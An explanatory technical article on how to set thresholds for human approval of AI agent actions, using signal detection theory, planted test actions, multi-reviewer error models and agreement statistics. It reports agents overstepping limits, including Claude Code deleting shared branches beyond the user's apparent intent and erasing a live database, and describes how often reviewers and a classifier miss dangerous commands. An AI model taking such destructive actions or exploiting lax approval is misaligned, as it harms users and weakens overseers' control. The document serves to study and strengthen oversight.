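# Human approval of AI actions: setting decision thresholds when the approval signal is noisy

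## What an approval tells you and the errors a rule can make

Human approval is a safeguard for AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The system proposes an action, a person approves or refuses it, and a rule determines whether the action runs. People wrongly approve some actions and wrongly refuse others, so whoever writes the rule must decide how much approval is enough. Doctors face a similar problem with imperfect diagnostic tests, and medicine has long used much of the theory below.

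An everyday example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. It can stop before running a command and request the user's approval. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the request shows the command `npm test`, a short description (it runs the test suite) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer no, answer yes, answer yes and turn off the question for commands of that form, or answer yes and hand later decisions to an automatic checker. If the user clicks yes, the tests run and very likely nothing bad happens.

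Whether running the tests was acceptable depended on the command and on what the user wanted, and clicking yes did not change that. The yes is an *approval signal*, the term for whatever the reviewer returns about a proposed action, whether a yes, a no or a graded rating. The signal is evidence about acceptability, and it can be wrong. What happened next depended on the rule, which here lets a command run after a single yes.

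Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel line of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Whether the command was fine or destructive depended on which branches the user meant, which the command itself didn't show. A working definition is therefore that an action is acceptable if the person responsible for it, knowing what it would do, would want it to run. A hurried approval from someone who hasn't understood the command is not enough to make it acceptable.

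A rule can also permit more or less than the reply approved. A user who picks "don't ask again" has judged one command, but the rule then permits later commands the user has never seen. In the other direction, an action can be approved and still not run. Developers can attach their own checks, which Claude Code calls hooks, to run before each action. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook that returns "allow" does not override rules that deny the action or require asking the user first. A rule's *threshold* is the amount of approval it requires before an action runs, such as one yes, two yeses from different people, or a rating of at least 8 out of 10.

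### The errors

A *false acceptance* occurs when an unacceptable action runs, and a *false rejection* when the rule refuses an acceptable one. Published work often uses other names, which can mislead. For example, Anthropic evaluates a checker that looks for dangerous actions, so it calls a blocked harmless action a false positive and a dangerous action that gets through a false negative.

The two errors need separate counts because they rarely do equal harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty of 50 to letting an agent carry out a forbidden action automatically and a penalty of 1 to interrupting a person over a safe one. Turan chose those values rather than measuring them, but few people who run a production database would consider the two errors equally bad.

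When the agent offers several proposals at once, the rule can also make a *wrong selection*, which means picking an unacceptable action when an acceptable one was available, or a worse action over a better one. Suppose an agent needs disk space and proposes to clear a cache, delete old logs or delete a backup. The reviewer rates deleting the backup highest because it frees the most space, and the rule runs the proposal with the highest rating. The agent then deletes the backup, which is unacceptable, even though the list included an acceptable action.

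Delay counts against a rule even when every decision is correct. It depends on how many responses the rule requires, how long each takes to arrive, and how many new proposals the agent has to make after refusals. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic checker stands in for the person. When it refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. Anthropic reports that a false rejection therefore usually leads to a single retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and turns to a human. Sending an action to a human reviewer instead of deciding it automatically is called *escalation*. It replaces the delay from further retries with a wait for the reviewer.

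### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no judgements from unreliable evidence. It grew out of work on radar and statistics in the early 1950s, and David Green and John Swets wrote the standard treatment for psychologists, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

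The theory assumes that each proposed action gives the reviewer an impression of how acceptable it is, which can be placed on a single scale. Acceptable actions tend to land higher on the scale, but a harmless command can look alarming and a harmful one can look routine. Plotted by frequency, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for acceptable actions to the right of the curve for unacceptable ones. The reviewer approves an action whenever the impression exceeds some inner cut-off.

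Two numbers then describe the reviewer. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer's answers carry no information. The *criterion* is the position of the reviewer's own mental cut-off. It is separate from the rule's threshold, which is a written setting that someone can edit.

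Take a reviewer who approves 90% of acceptable actions and 30% of unacceptable ones. Call these probabilities *a* and *b*, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. The *catch rate*, the share of unacceptable actions the reviewer refuses, is 1 − b, or 70%. To get d′, convert each probability into a distance on the standard bell curve (the function usually written z) and subtract:

d′ = z(a) − z(b) = 1.282 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.81

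We can also work out the reviewer's criterion, or cut-off. If the unacceptable curve is centred at 0 and the acceptable curve at 1.81, the cut-off must be at 0.52 for 30% of the unacceptable curve to lie above it. This is below the midpoint between the curves, 0.90, so this reviewer leans towards approving.

If the same reviewer became stricter and moved the cut-off up to the midpoint, they would approve about 82% of acceptable actions and 18% of unacceptable ones. Sensitivity (d′) would stay at 1.81, so the reviewer would make fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Reducing both at once requires a larger d′. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes in its summary of the theory that an observer can adjust the cut-off to the rewards and penalties attached to each outcome.

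Comparing signal-detection results across papers requires checking what each paper counts as a "hit". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models acting as overseers, counts the correct rejection of flawed work as a hit, whereas the calculation above counts the approval of acceptable work. The value of d′ is the same under either convention, but the sign of the criterion flips. The formula also assumes that the two curves have equal spread. One pair of approval rates cannot test that assumption, so the figure of 1.81 is more reliable as a description of this reviewer at this cut-off than as a prediction of what a stricter cut-off would yield.

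### A thousand actions, one click each

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unacceptable. The *base rate*, the share of proposed actions that are unacceptable, is 2%. The reviewer with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 answers once for each action.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| Unacceptable actions | 6 | 14 | 20 |
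| Total | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |

If the rule is to run every action that gets one approval, the 6 unacceptable actions that were approved are false acceptances, and the 98 acceptable actions that were rejected are false rejections. Among the 888 approved actions, 0.7% are unacceptable, down from 2% before review. The improvement is modest for a reviewer who catches 70% of unacceptable actions.

The *likelihood ratio* of a response is its probability if the action is acceptable divided by its probability if the action is not. It measures how far the response should shift belief. For a yes, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Before review, the odds that an action was acceptable were 980 to 20, or 49 to 1, and a yes raises them to 147 to 1. For a no, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, which lowers the odds to 7 to 1, so seven in eight of the actions this reviewer refuses are acceptable. The refusals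 are still useful because they include 14 of the 20 bad actions, but a user who investigates them will mostly find nothing wrong and may conclude that the reviewer is fussy.

If the same reviewer oversees a worse agent, one that proposes 200 unacceptable actions in every 1,000, the reviewer approves 720 acceptable actions and 60 unacceptable ones. About one approved action in thirteen is then bad. Of the 220 refusals, 140 are correct. The reviewer judges actions just as before, with d′ still 1.81. The chance that an approved action is acceptable also depends on how often the agent proposes unacceptable ones, so a rule that works for one agent can fail when somebody gives that agent new tools or a riskier job.

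The base rate also makes accuracy a misleading score. In the original example, the reviewer is right on 896 of 1,000 actions, but someone who approved everything would be right on 980 and would stop nothing. A log of clicks doesn't reveal b, because nobody has marked which of the 888 approved actions were bad. One way to estimate b is to insert *planted test actions*, harmless items made to look like unacceptable actions, and see whether the reviewer refuses them.

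Refusals add delay and a little risk. If the agent replaces each refused action with a new proposal drawn from the same mix, finishing 1,000 tasks takes about 1,126 reviews, and the expected number of unacceptable actions that run rises from 6 to nearly 7. If each review takes ten minutes, the agent spends about 188 hours waiting. A stricter reviewer, with the cut-off at the midpoint, would let through about 4 unacceptable actions on the first pass and refuse about 180 acceptable ones. Whether the stricter cut-off is better depends on how bad each kind of error is.

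### Where the noise comes from

Together, a and b measure how often a reviewer errs, but not why. Four sources of noise matter when designing a rule: random lapses, a tendency to be lenient or strict, missing information, and real disagreement about what is acceptable. Each needs a different remedy, and spending money on the wrong one helps very little.

A lapse is a click made without judging the action, and fatigue can make lapses more common. If the reviewer in the example clicks yes without reading on one prompt in ten, and approves 22% of unacceptable actions when reading, b is about 0.30, and 2 of the 6 false acceptances come from unread prompts. A second look helps here if it is independent of the first, because the same prompt would go unread both times only once in a hundred. Researchers can estimate lapses separately. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal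 changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, varied the difficulty of a visual monitoring task and fitted a curve with distinct parameters for sensitivity, bias, lapses and guesses. This method needs items of graded difficulty, which an ordinary approval log doesn't contain.

A reviewer with a habit reads and understands the prompt but sets their criterion in the wrong place, leaning towards yes or no more than the consequences of each error justify. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A habit of leniency is one possible reason, but the figure alone can't establish that, because a reviewer should approve most actions if most are harmless. If the reviewer does have a habit, one remedy is to explain the consequences of each error and reward the reviewer accordingly. Another is to adjust the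 rule's threshold to compensate. Adding a second reviewer would help less if both had the same habit than if their habits differed.

Even an attentive, well-calibrated reviewer gets the answer wrong when the deciding fact is not on the screen. In Anthropic's example, the same command to upload code is routine if the destination is the team's private repository and a leak if it is public. In a more damaging case, reported by Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on the engineer Alexey Grigorev's new laptop left his automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and Claude Code erased the database behind a working website. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* traces the loss to several reasonable-looking decisions, including running the agent with its permission prompts off and approving a command that destroys infrastructure. Grigorev recovered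 the data with help from Amazon's cloud support.

People can approve faulty work with high confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the supplied checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In the other 43 they handed over broken code, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would have exposed few of the misses. The information they needed was available, since they could read the code or write a test. Those who succeeded spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

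Approvers who lack information need to be shown it, such as the destination of an upload, the list of what a command will delete, or a test that covers the doubtful case. Extra reviewers who look at the same screen will mostly make the same mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions at every decision, and that present interfaces don't support this. It is a position paper, but Grigorev's case fits its description well.

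Disagreement between reviewers makes it unclear what counts as an error. Turan had a language model judge 125 proposed agent actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe and the cautious reviewer 45. Overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.52. Because the reviewers were simulated and Turan deliberately included many hard cases, the result says little about how often human colleagues would disagree over ordinary commands. But if two competent people hold different standards, the same approval can be correct by one standard and a false acceptance by the other, so a and b have no fixed values until somebody chooses a standard. Collecting more approvals would then measure how common each standard is among the reviewers.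 The organisation has to decide whose standard counts, and write it down, before it measures anyone against it.

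## Measuring how well a reviewer separates good actions from bad

The reviewer in the running example approves 888 of the 1,000 actions. A person who ignored the prompts and clicked yes at random 88.8% of the time would leave the same log, with a and b both at 0.888 and a d′ of zero. The approval rate mixes three quantities:

approval rate = a × (1 − base rate) + b × base rate

The approval rate alone cannot determine the base rate, a and b. If the base rate is known to be 2% and the approval rate is 88.8%, a must lie between 0.886 and 0.906, but b could be anything from 0 to 1, because the 20 unacceptable actions have little effect on the total number of approvals.

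The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That difference is some evidence of reflexive approval, though a plan may simply contain more to object to. The 97% also excludes commands that never produce a prompt, and 62% of users have at some time switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

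### Planted test actions

Auditors can estimate the catch rate by planting test actions they know are unacceptable and measuring the share that the reviewer refuses. To estimate a, they can check a random sample of ordinary actions and measure the share of acceptable ones that the reviewer approved. When unacceptable actions are rare, the reviewer's approval rate for ordinary actions is also a good estimate of a.

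In August 2026, Anthropic reported the largest published test of this kind on coding agents. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

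Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% when the dangerous prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. The classifier that checks commands in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. As the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog, the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands.

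The study has several limits. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, so a careless approval could not damage code they cared about, and people protecting their own projects may read more closely. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default. In its account, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands in those sessions. Those rates matter for the comparison because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

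Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the 13.6% is an average over people. It could arise if every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or if 143 testers always notice and the other 910 never do. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different testers, those who saw the dangerous prompt early and those who saw it late.

### From approval rates to the strength of a yes

Combining the two figures from Anthropic gives a rough idea of how informative an ordinary click is. Here a is 0.97, from real use, and b is 0.864, from the study. This is only an illustration, because it mixes users working on their own projects with paid testers in an artificial setting.

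likelihood ratio of a yes = 0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

d′ = z(0.97) − z(0.864) = 1.88 − 1.10 ≈ 0.8

If 20 in 1,000 actions are unacceptable, a yes from this composite reviewer raises the odds that an action is acceptable from 49:1 to 55:1. About 1.8% of the approved actions would be unacceptable, compared with 2% before review. A no changes the odds more, lowering them from 49:1 to roughly 11:1, because its likelihood ratio is 0.03 / 0.136, or about 0.22.

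Mixing the populations makes d′ much less reliable than the likelihood ratio of a yes. The ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.864, or 1.16, however many harmless prompts the testers approved, because a cannot exceed 1. But d′ would be about 0.2 if they approved 90% of harmless prompts and about 1.2 if they approved 99%.

Two smaller experiments measured both a and b on the same people. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed invented office tasks to 80 volunteers, split between four designs of approval screen. Twenty of them saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and each judged six benign and six malicious requests. They approved 110 of the 120 benign requests and 66 of the 120 malicious ones.

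*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recruited people who did not work in software and had them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. In one arm, 34 people approved or refused the assistant's 18 actions one at a time. The tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other 7 were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the tasks called for.

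| Source | Acceptable actions approved (a) | Unacceptable actions approved (b) | Likelihood ratio of a yes | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two populations combined | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The likelihood ratios and d′ values are calculated from the published rates. They can't be used to rank the three groups of reviewers, because the people, the screens, the kinds of danger and the frequency of bad requests all differed. Half of the requests were bad in the office tasks, 7 in 18 in the simulated day, and one per session in Anthropic's study.

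The d′ in the bottom row happens to equal that of the reviewer in the running example, but it depends heavily on which seven overreach actions Yan chose. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Without the airport call, b drops from 40% to 32%. Yan counts anything the task did not require as overreach, but many travellers would be glad of the call, so there is a case for excluding it as acceptable in the sense used so far.

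A catch rate therefore applies only to the set of planted actions used to measure it. An organisation worried about leaked data learns little from how well its reviewers spot deleted files. It should plant examples of the kinds of harm it cares about, from blatant to subtle, and keep a separate count for each kind. It also needs to vary the wording, or reviewers will learn to recognise the planted actions.

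### How many planted actions are enough

Chance makes any measured rate uncertain. For 143 refusals in 1,053 sessions, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of roughly 11.6% to 15.8%. That is narrow enough for most purposes, but it accounts only for chance in which testers took part, not for the study's other limits.

Measuring one reviewer is harder, because one person can only judge so many planted actions. The number needed to pin down a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is about

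n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a catch rate near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this comes to 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 80 planted actions. A margin of 5 points requires four times as many, about 320. If a reviewer refuses 14 of 20 planted actions in a spot check, the interval runs from 48% to 85%, which is too wide to distinguish a reviewer who misses half of the bad actions from one who misses one in six.

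Even after a test with 80 planted bad actions, it remains quite uncertain how strongly a yes indicates that an action is good. If a, the chance that the reviewer approves a good action, is 0.9 and b, the chance that they approve a bad one, is between 0.2 and 0.4, the likelihood ratio of a yes is between 2.25 and 4.5. A perfect score can also be misleading, because a reviewer who approves one bad action in ten still has about a 4% chance of refusing 30 planted actions in a row.

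The number of planted actions also determines how long the measurement takes. If one prompt in 50 is planted, a reviewer has to answer 4,000 prompts to see 80 planted ones, and may not be equally careful throughout. Recording how many prompts came before each planted one helps check for a decline like the one in Anthropic's study. Pooling a team's results is quicker. Twenty reviewers who each judge 20 planted actions give 400 answers, enough to estimate the team's average to within about 5 percentage points if the reviewers are alike. If they differ a lot, the average is less certain and a poor guide to any one reviewer.

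### Estimating error rates without known answers

If several reviewers have judged the same actions, their pattern of agreement gives some information about how often each of them errs, even when nobody can plant actions or establish the right answers afterwards. If two reviewers usually agree and a third often disagrees with both, the third is probably making more mistakes.

The standard way to use this is the Dawid–Skene model. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. The model treats the correct label of each action as hidden and has a separate a and b for each reviewer. Fitting it means finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. For yes-or-no approvals, the procedure is as follows.

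1. Guess the base rate, and guess a and b for each reviewer, with a larger than b.
2. Using those guesses, calculate for each action the probability that it is acceptable, given the answers it received.
3. Treat those probabilities as fractional labels, and recalculate the base rate and every reviewer's a and b from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three reviewers all start with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, and the base rate starts at 2%. The first reviewer approves an action and the other two refuse it. The probability that an action is acceptable and gets these answers is 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00882. The probability that it is unacceptable and gets them is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.00294. Given these answers, the action is therefore 75% likely to be acceptable. If all three had refused, the probability would be 12.5%.

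In step 3, the action with one approval counts as three quarters of an acceptable action and one quarter of an unacceptable one. The first reviewer's new b is the sum of the unacceptable fractions for the actions they approved, divided by the sum for all actions. This action adds 0.25 to both sums because they approved it. The new base rate is the average unacceptable fraction.

Estimating reviewers' error rates from their answers alone requires at least three reviewers. *TrueLabel + Confusions*, a 2012 paper on analysing multiple ratings, gives a general count of the model's unknowns. With three reviewers and two labels, there are seven: the base rate and two error rates for each reviewer. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers, just enough to match the unknowns. With two reviewers, there are five unknowns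 and only three independent numbers, too few to determine the error rates.

Labels from another source can supply the missing information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to only two labellers, both language models, and took its starting values from 400 items that people had labelled. With two labellers, the final estimates must depend heavily on those starting values. For approvals, planted actions can constrain the estimates more firmly than starting values do, because their labels can stay fixed at "unacceptable" in every round.

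The starting guess matters even with three reviewers. The model fits the data equally well if the labels "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are swapped throughout, and starting with a above b steers it towards the sensible version. The procedure can also settle on a local maximum, a fit that is better than those close to it but not the best overall, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) points out. Running the procedure from several starting points is a simple way to check for this.

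A subtler problem is omitting the base rate. The pseudocode in *SkillAggregation* (2024) leaves it out of step 2, which amounts to assuming that half of all items belong to each class. This may do little harm when the classes are balanced. If 2% of actions are unacceptable, it would be a serious mistake, because the action with one approval and two refusals would be rated 6% likely to be acceptable instead of 75%.

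The model also relies on assumptions that approvals can easily violate. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two: each annotator behaves the same way throughout, and annotators' errors are independent given the true label. The first fails when a reviewer gets tired, and the second fails when reviewers miss the same problems. Suppose 10 of the 20 unacceptable actions are uploads to a public address, and the screen doesn't show the address. These uploads look exactly like acceptable actions, so each reviewer approves 90% of them. Each reviewer approves 30% of the other 10, so the true b is 0.6. The model can't distinguish the hidden uploads from acceptable actions, so it counts them as acceptable and estimates b at about 0.3 and the base rate at about 1%. Adding reviewers who see the same screen doesn't correct these estimates, but planting uploads to a public address would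 reveal the error.

*Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that actions also vary in difficulty, which the basic model ignores. If some bad actions are hard for everyone to recognize, reviewers will tend to miss the same ones.

The method also needs many reviews when bad actions are rare. In the running example, three reviewers judging all 1,000 actions would unanimously refuse only about 8, and all the information about b would come from 20 unacceptable actions. To include 80 of them, each reviewer would have to judge 4,000 actions, for a total of 12,000 reviews. The estimate would still be less precise than with 80 planted actions per reviewer, because the model also has to estimate which actions are bad. The method therefore suits organisations that already have several people review the same actions, or agents that often take bad actions.

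### When reviewers disagree about the right answer

Both approaches presume that each action has a correct label. Where competent people differ over what is acceptable, that presumption weakens, and researchers usually gauge the problem by having several people label the same actions. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who each approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as

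κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own overall approval rate but answered independently. Fleiss' kappa, which Turan used, and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters on the same scale.

When bad actions are rare, kappa can be low even if reviewers share the same standard. If two such reviewers both have a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 and err independently, they agree on 81.5% of the 1,000 actions in the running example, but chance agreement is 80.1%, so kappa is only 0.07. If half of the actions were unacceptable, the same reviewers would agree only 70% of the time, but kappa would rise to 0.375. A low kappa from an ordinary approval log is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers hold different standards, and comparing kappas across studies requires knowing how common each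 label was.

The kappa of 0.52 among Turan's simulated reviewers seems to reflect a difference in strictness. The cautious and compliance-minded personas agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.71, but the pragmatic persona agreed with them at only 0.42 and 0.47. Their majority verdict matched the reference labels for 74% of the actions, though those labels were Turan's judgement alone.

Human raters have produced similar figures on similar questions. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students labeled 156 proposed actions, such as deleting a file or moving a meeting, by whether an assistant should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.54 on whether to act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. They were unanimous on 79 of the 156 actions. In 12 cases the instruction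 no longer asked for the proposed action, and the majority still said to go ahead in 8 of them. Yan's participants showed the same leniency toward the airport call.

Discussion between raters doesn't always help. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a colleague labelled 120 episodes in which agents handled customers' requests about flights and purchases. At first they agreed on whether the agent had followed company policy in 65% of episodes. After they met, settled on a common criterion and judged again, agreement rose to 74%. Kappa was still only 0.31, because both now answered "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for whether the agent had been right to change the customer's records or leave them alone.

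Agreement was even lower when raters had to decide when to intervene. In Modgil's *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators marked where a supervisor should intervene in one coding agent's 56-step run. Alpha was 0.05, and the three never all marked the same step. This is a single run, and kappa-type measures tend to be low when there are few marks, but the annotators also differed widely in how many steps they flagged (6, 8 and 15).

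At the other extreme, the two annotators in *LPS-Bench* (2026) disagreed on only 6 of 216 agent runs. Each run came with its own written safety criterion, so the annotators checked whether the agent had met it rather than deciding what "safe" meant. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 among trained experts who flagged harmful tool calls step by step. Agreement can be lower even with written boundaries. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether agents had respected stated limits on their authority, and gave the same answer on 128 of 160 runs (80%). These studies used different actions and raters, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the written criteria, but a specific criterion is the most likely explanation for the near-perfect agreement in *LPS-Bench*.

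This kind of disagreement distorts measurements of b. Suppose a fifth of the planted actions are ones that the reviewer, by a reasonable standard, considers acceptable and approves 90% of the time. A reviewer whose b is 0.3 on the rest will appear to have a b of 0.42. Planting only actions that a panel unanimously calls unacceptable avoids this, but such actions are probably easier to spot than the average bad action, which would make the measured catch rate somewhat too high. In Pochampally's set, requiring unanimity would also have discarded half of the cases. The contested cases are still useful for finding where the written standard is unclear, provided nobody counts them as reviewer mistakes until the organisation has decided the right answer.

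## Setting the threshold for a single approval

Once an organisation has estimates of a and b, it can work out how much a yes should count for. The rule can either run a proposed action or refuse it, and either choice can be a mistake. Take the cost of one false rejection as the unit, and let a false acceptance cost K units. If the action is acceptable with probability p, given the reviewer's response, running it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × K and refusing it has an expected cost of p. Running it is cheaper when p / (1 − p), the odds that it is acceptable, is greater than K. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the odds before review multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the response, so the rule should run the action when

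prior odds × likelihood ratio > K

In the running example, the prior odds are 49 to 1. A yes raises them to 147 to 1, and a no lowers them to 7 to 1. If K is 50, the ratio Turan assumed, the best policy is to run what the reviewer approves and refuse the rest. Its expected loss is 6 × 50 + 98 = 398 units per 1,000 actions, compared with 1,000 units for running everything and 980 for running nothing. The same policy is best for any K between 7 and 147. Below 7, running even the actions the reviewer refuses would lose less, so there would be no reason to ask the reviewer.

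Few people can name a value of K directly. It is easier to ask how many harmless actions they would be willing to refuse in order to stop one harmful one. The answer depends on the action, since deleting a file that has a backup is far less serious than deleting the only copy. It also depends on what happens after a refusal. If the agent simply tries again, as in Claude Code's auto mode, a refusal does little harm and K is large. An organisation will therefore usually want a separate K and base rate for each broad class of action.

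Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, derives a different formula for software that either acts alone or passes the case to a person. Escalation takes the reviewer's time whether or not the action was good, so the software should act only when its confidence exceeds 1 − (cost of an escalation / cost of a wrong action). If the cost of a wrong action is 50 times that of an escalation, the threshold is 98%, almost the same as the 50/51 from the formula above.

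### When a single yes is not enough

If K is greater than the prior odds times a/b, a single yes from this reviewer cannot justify running the action. At K = 200, running the approved actions in the example gives a loss of 6 × 200 + 98 = 1,298 units, compared with 980 for refusing everything. Because the rule uses only one yes-or-no answer, the only way to make it stricter is to ignore the reviewer and never run the action.

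A worse agent can have the same effect. If 200 of every 1,000 actions are unacceptable, the prior odds that an action is acceptable are 4 to 1, and a yes raises them only to 12 to 1, well below the required 50 to 1. For this reviewer and K = 50, one yes is not enough when the base rate of unacceptable actions is above about 5.7%. With the composite reviewer built from Anthropic's figures, one yes is barely enough at a base rate of 2%, because it raises the odds only to 55 to 1.

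The likelihood ratio of a yes cannot exceed 1/b, which gives a quick test that needs only planted test actions. Suppose a false acceptance would be 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, as might be true of wiping a live database. With prior odds of 49 to 1, a yes needs a likelihood ratio above 20.4, so the reviewer must approve fewer than 4.9% of unacceptable actions even if they never refuse a good one. None of the groups in the previous section came close to a rate that low. The organisation can collect more evidence, such as a second reviewer's decision, or lower K by making the action reversible, for instance by taking a backup first.

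### Graded ratings

A yes doesn't show whether the reviewer was sure or nearly said no. If the reviewer gives a rating instead, the rule can treat those cases differently, and the cut-off becomes a written setting rather than the reviewer's unstated judgment. The test is the same, except that it uses the likelihood ratio of each rating instead of the likelihood ratio of a yes.

Suppose the reviewer in the running example rates actions from 1 to 5. Their impressions lie on the same scale as before, with unacceptable actions centred on 0 and acceptable ones on 1.81. They give a 1 when their impression is below 0.52, which is where they previously said no. Ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 start at 0.52, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 respectively.

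| Rating | Share of acceptable actions | Share of unacceptable actions | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the action is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 0.14 | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | 11% | 14% | 0.78 | 38 to 1 |
| 3 | 17% | 9.2% | 1.85 | 91 to 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 4.4% | 4.5 | 219 to 1 |
| 5 | 42% | 2.3% | 18.6 | 911 to 1 |

This reviewer would have approved an action rated 2 if asked for a yes or no, yet such an action is more likely to be unacceptable than one nobody has reviewed. At K = 50, the rule should refuse it and run anything rated 3 or higher. At K = 200, a rating of 4 is enough to run an action, although a plain yes was not.

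The next table shows what happens to the 1,000 actions as the threshold rises. The losses are in units of one false rejection, calculated from unrounded counts.

| Lowest rating that runs | Threshold on the scale | False acceptances | Acceptable actions refused | Cost at K = 50 | Cost at K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 6.0 | 98 | 398 | 3,098 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 206 | 365 | 1,793 |
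| 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 372 | 439 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 565 | 588 | 793 |

Each increase in the threshold prevents fewer false acceptances than the last and refuses more good actions for each one it prevents. Raising the threshold from 0.52 to 1.0 causes 38 extra refusals of good actions per false acceptance prevented, while raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 causes 219.

With a continuous scale, the best threshold can fall between these values. When both curves are normal with equal spread, the likelihood ratio at a point x is exp(d′x − d′²/2), and setting prior odds × likelihood ratio equal to K gives

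best threshold = d′/2 + ln(K / prior odds) / d′

For K = 50, the threshold is 0.903 + ln(50/49) / 1.81, or about 0.91. This is close to the midpoint between the curves because K happens to almost equal the prior odds. At 0.91, the rule accepts about 3.6 bad actions and refuses about 182 good ones, for a total loss of 363. Raising the threshold to 1.0 adds only 2 units of loss, so fine adjustment gains little.

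Because K enters through a logarithm, doubling it raises the best threshold by only 0.38. If an organisation can't decide whether a false acceptance is 50 or 100 times as bad as a false rejection, its choice is between thresholds of 0.91 and 1.30. Errors in the base rate shift the threshold in the same way, but the base rate can change by far more than a factor of two. For the agent that proposes 200 bad actions in 1,000, the best threshold at K = 50 is 2.30, and the rule would refuse 69% of the good actions.

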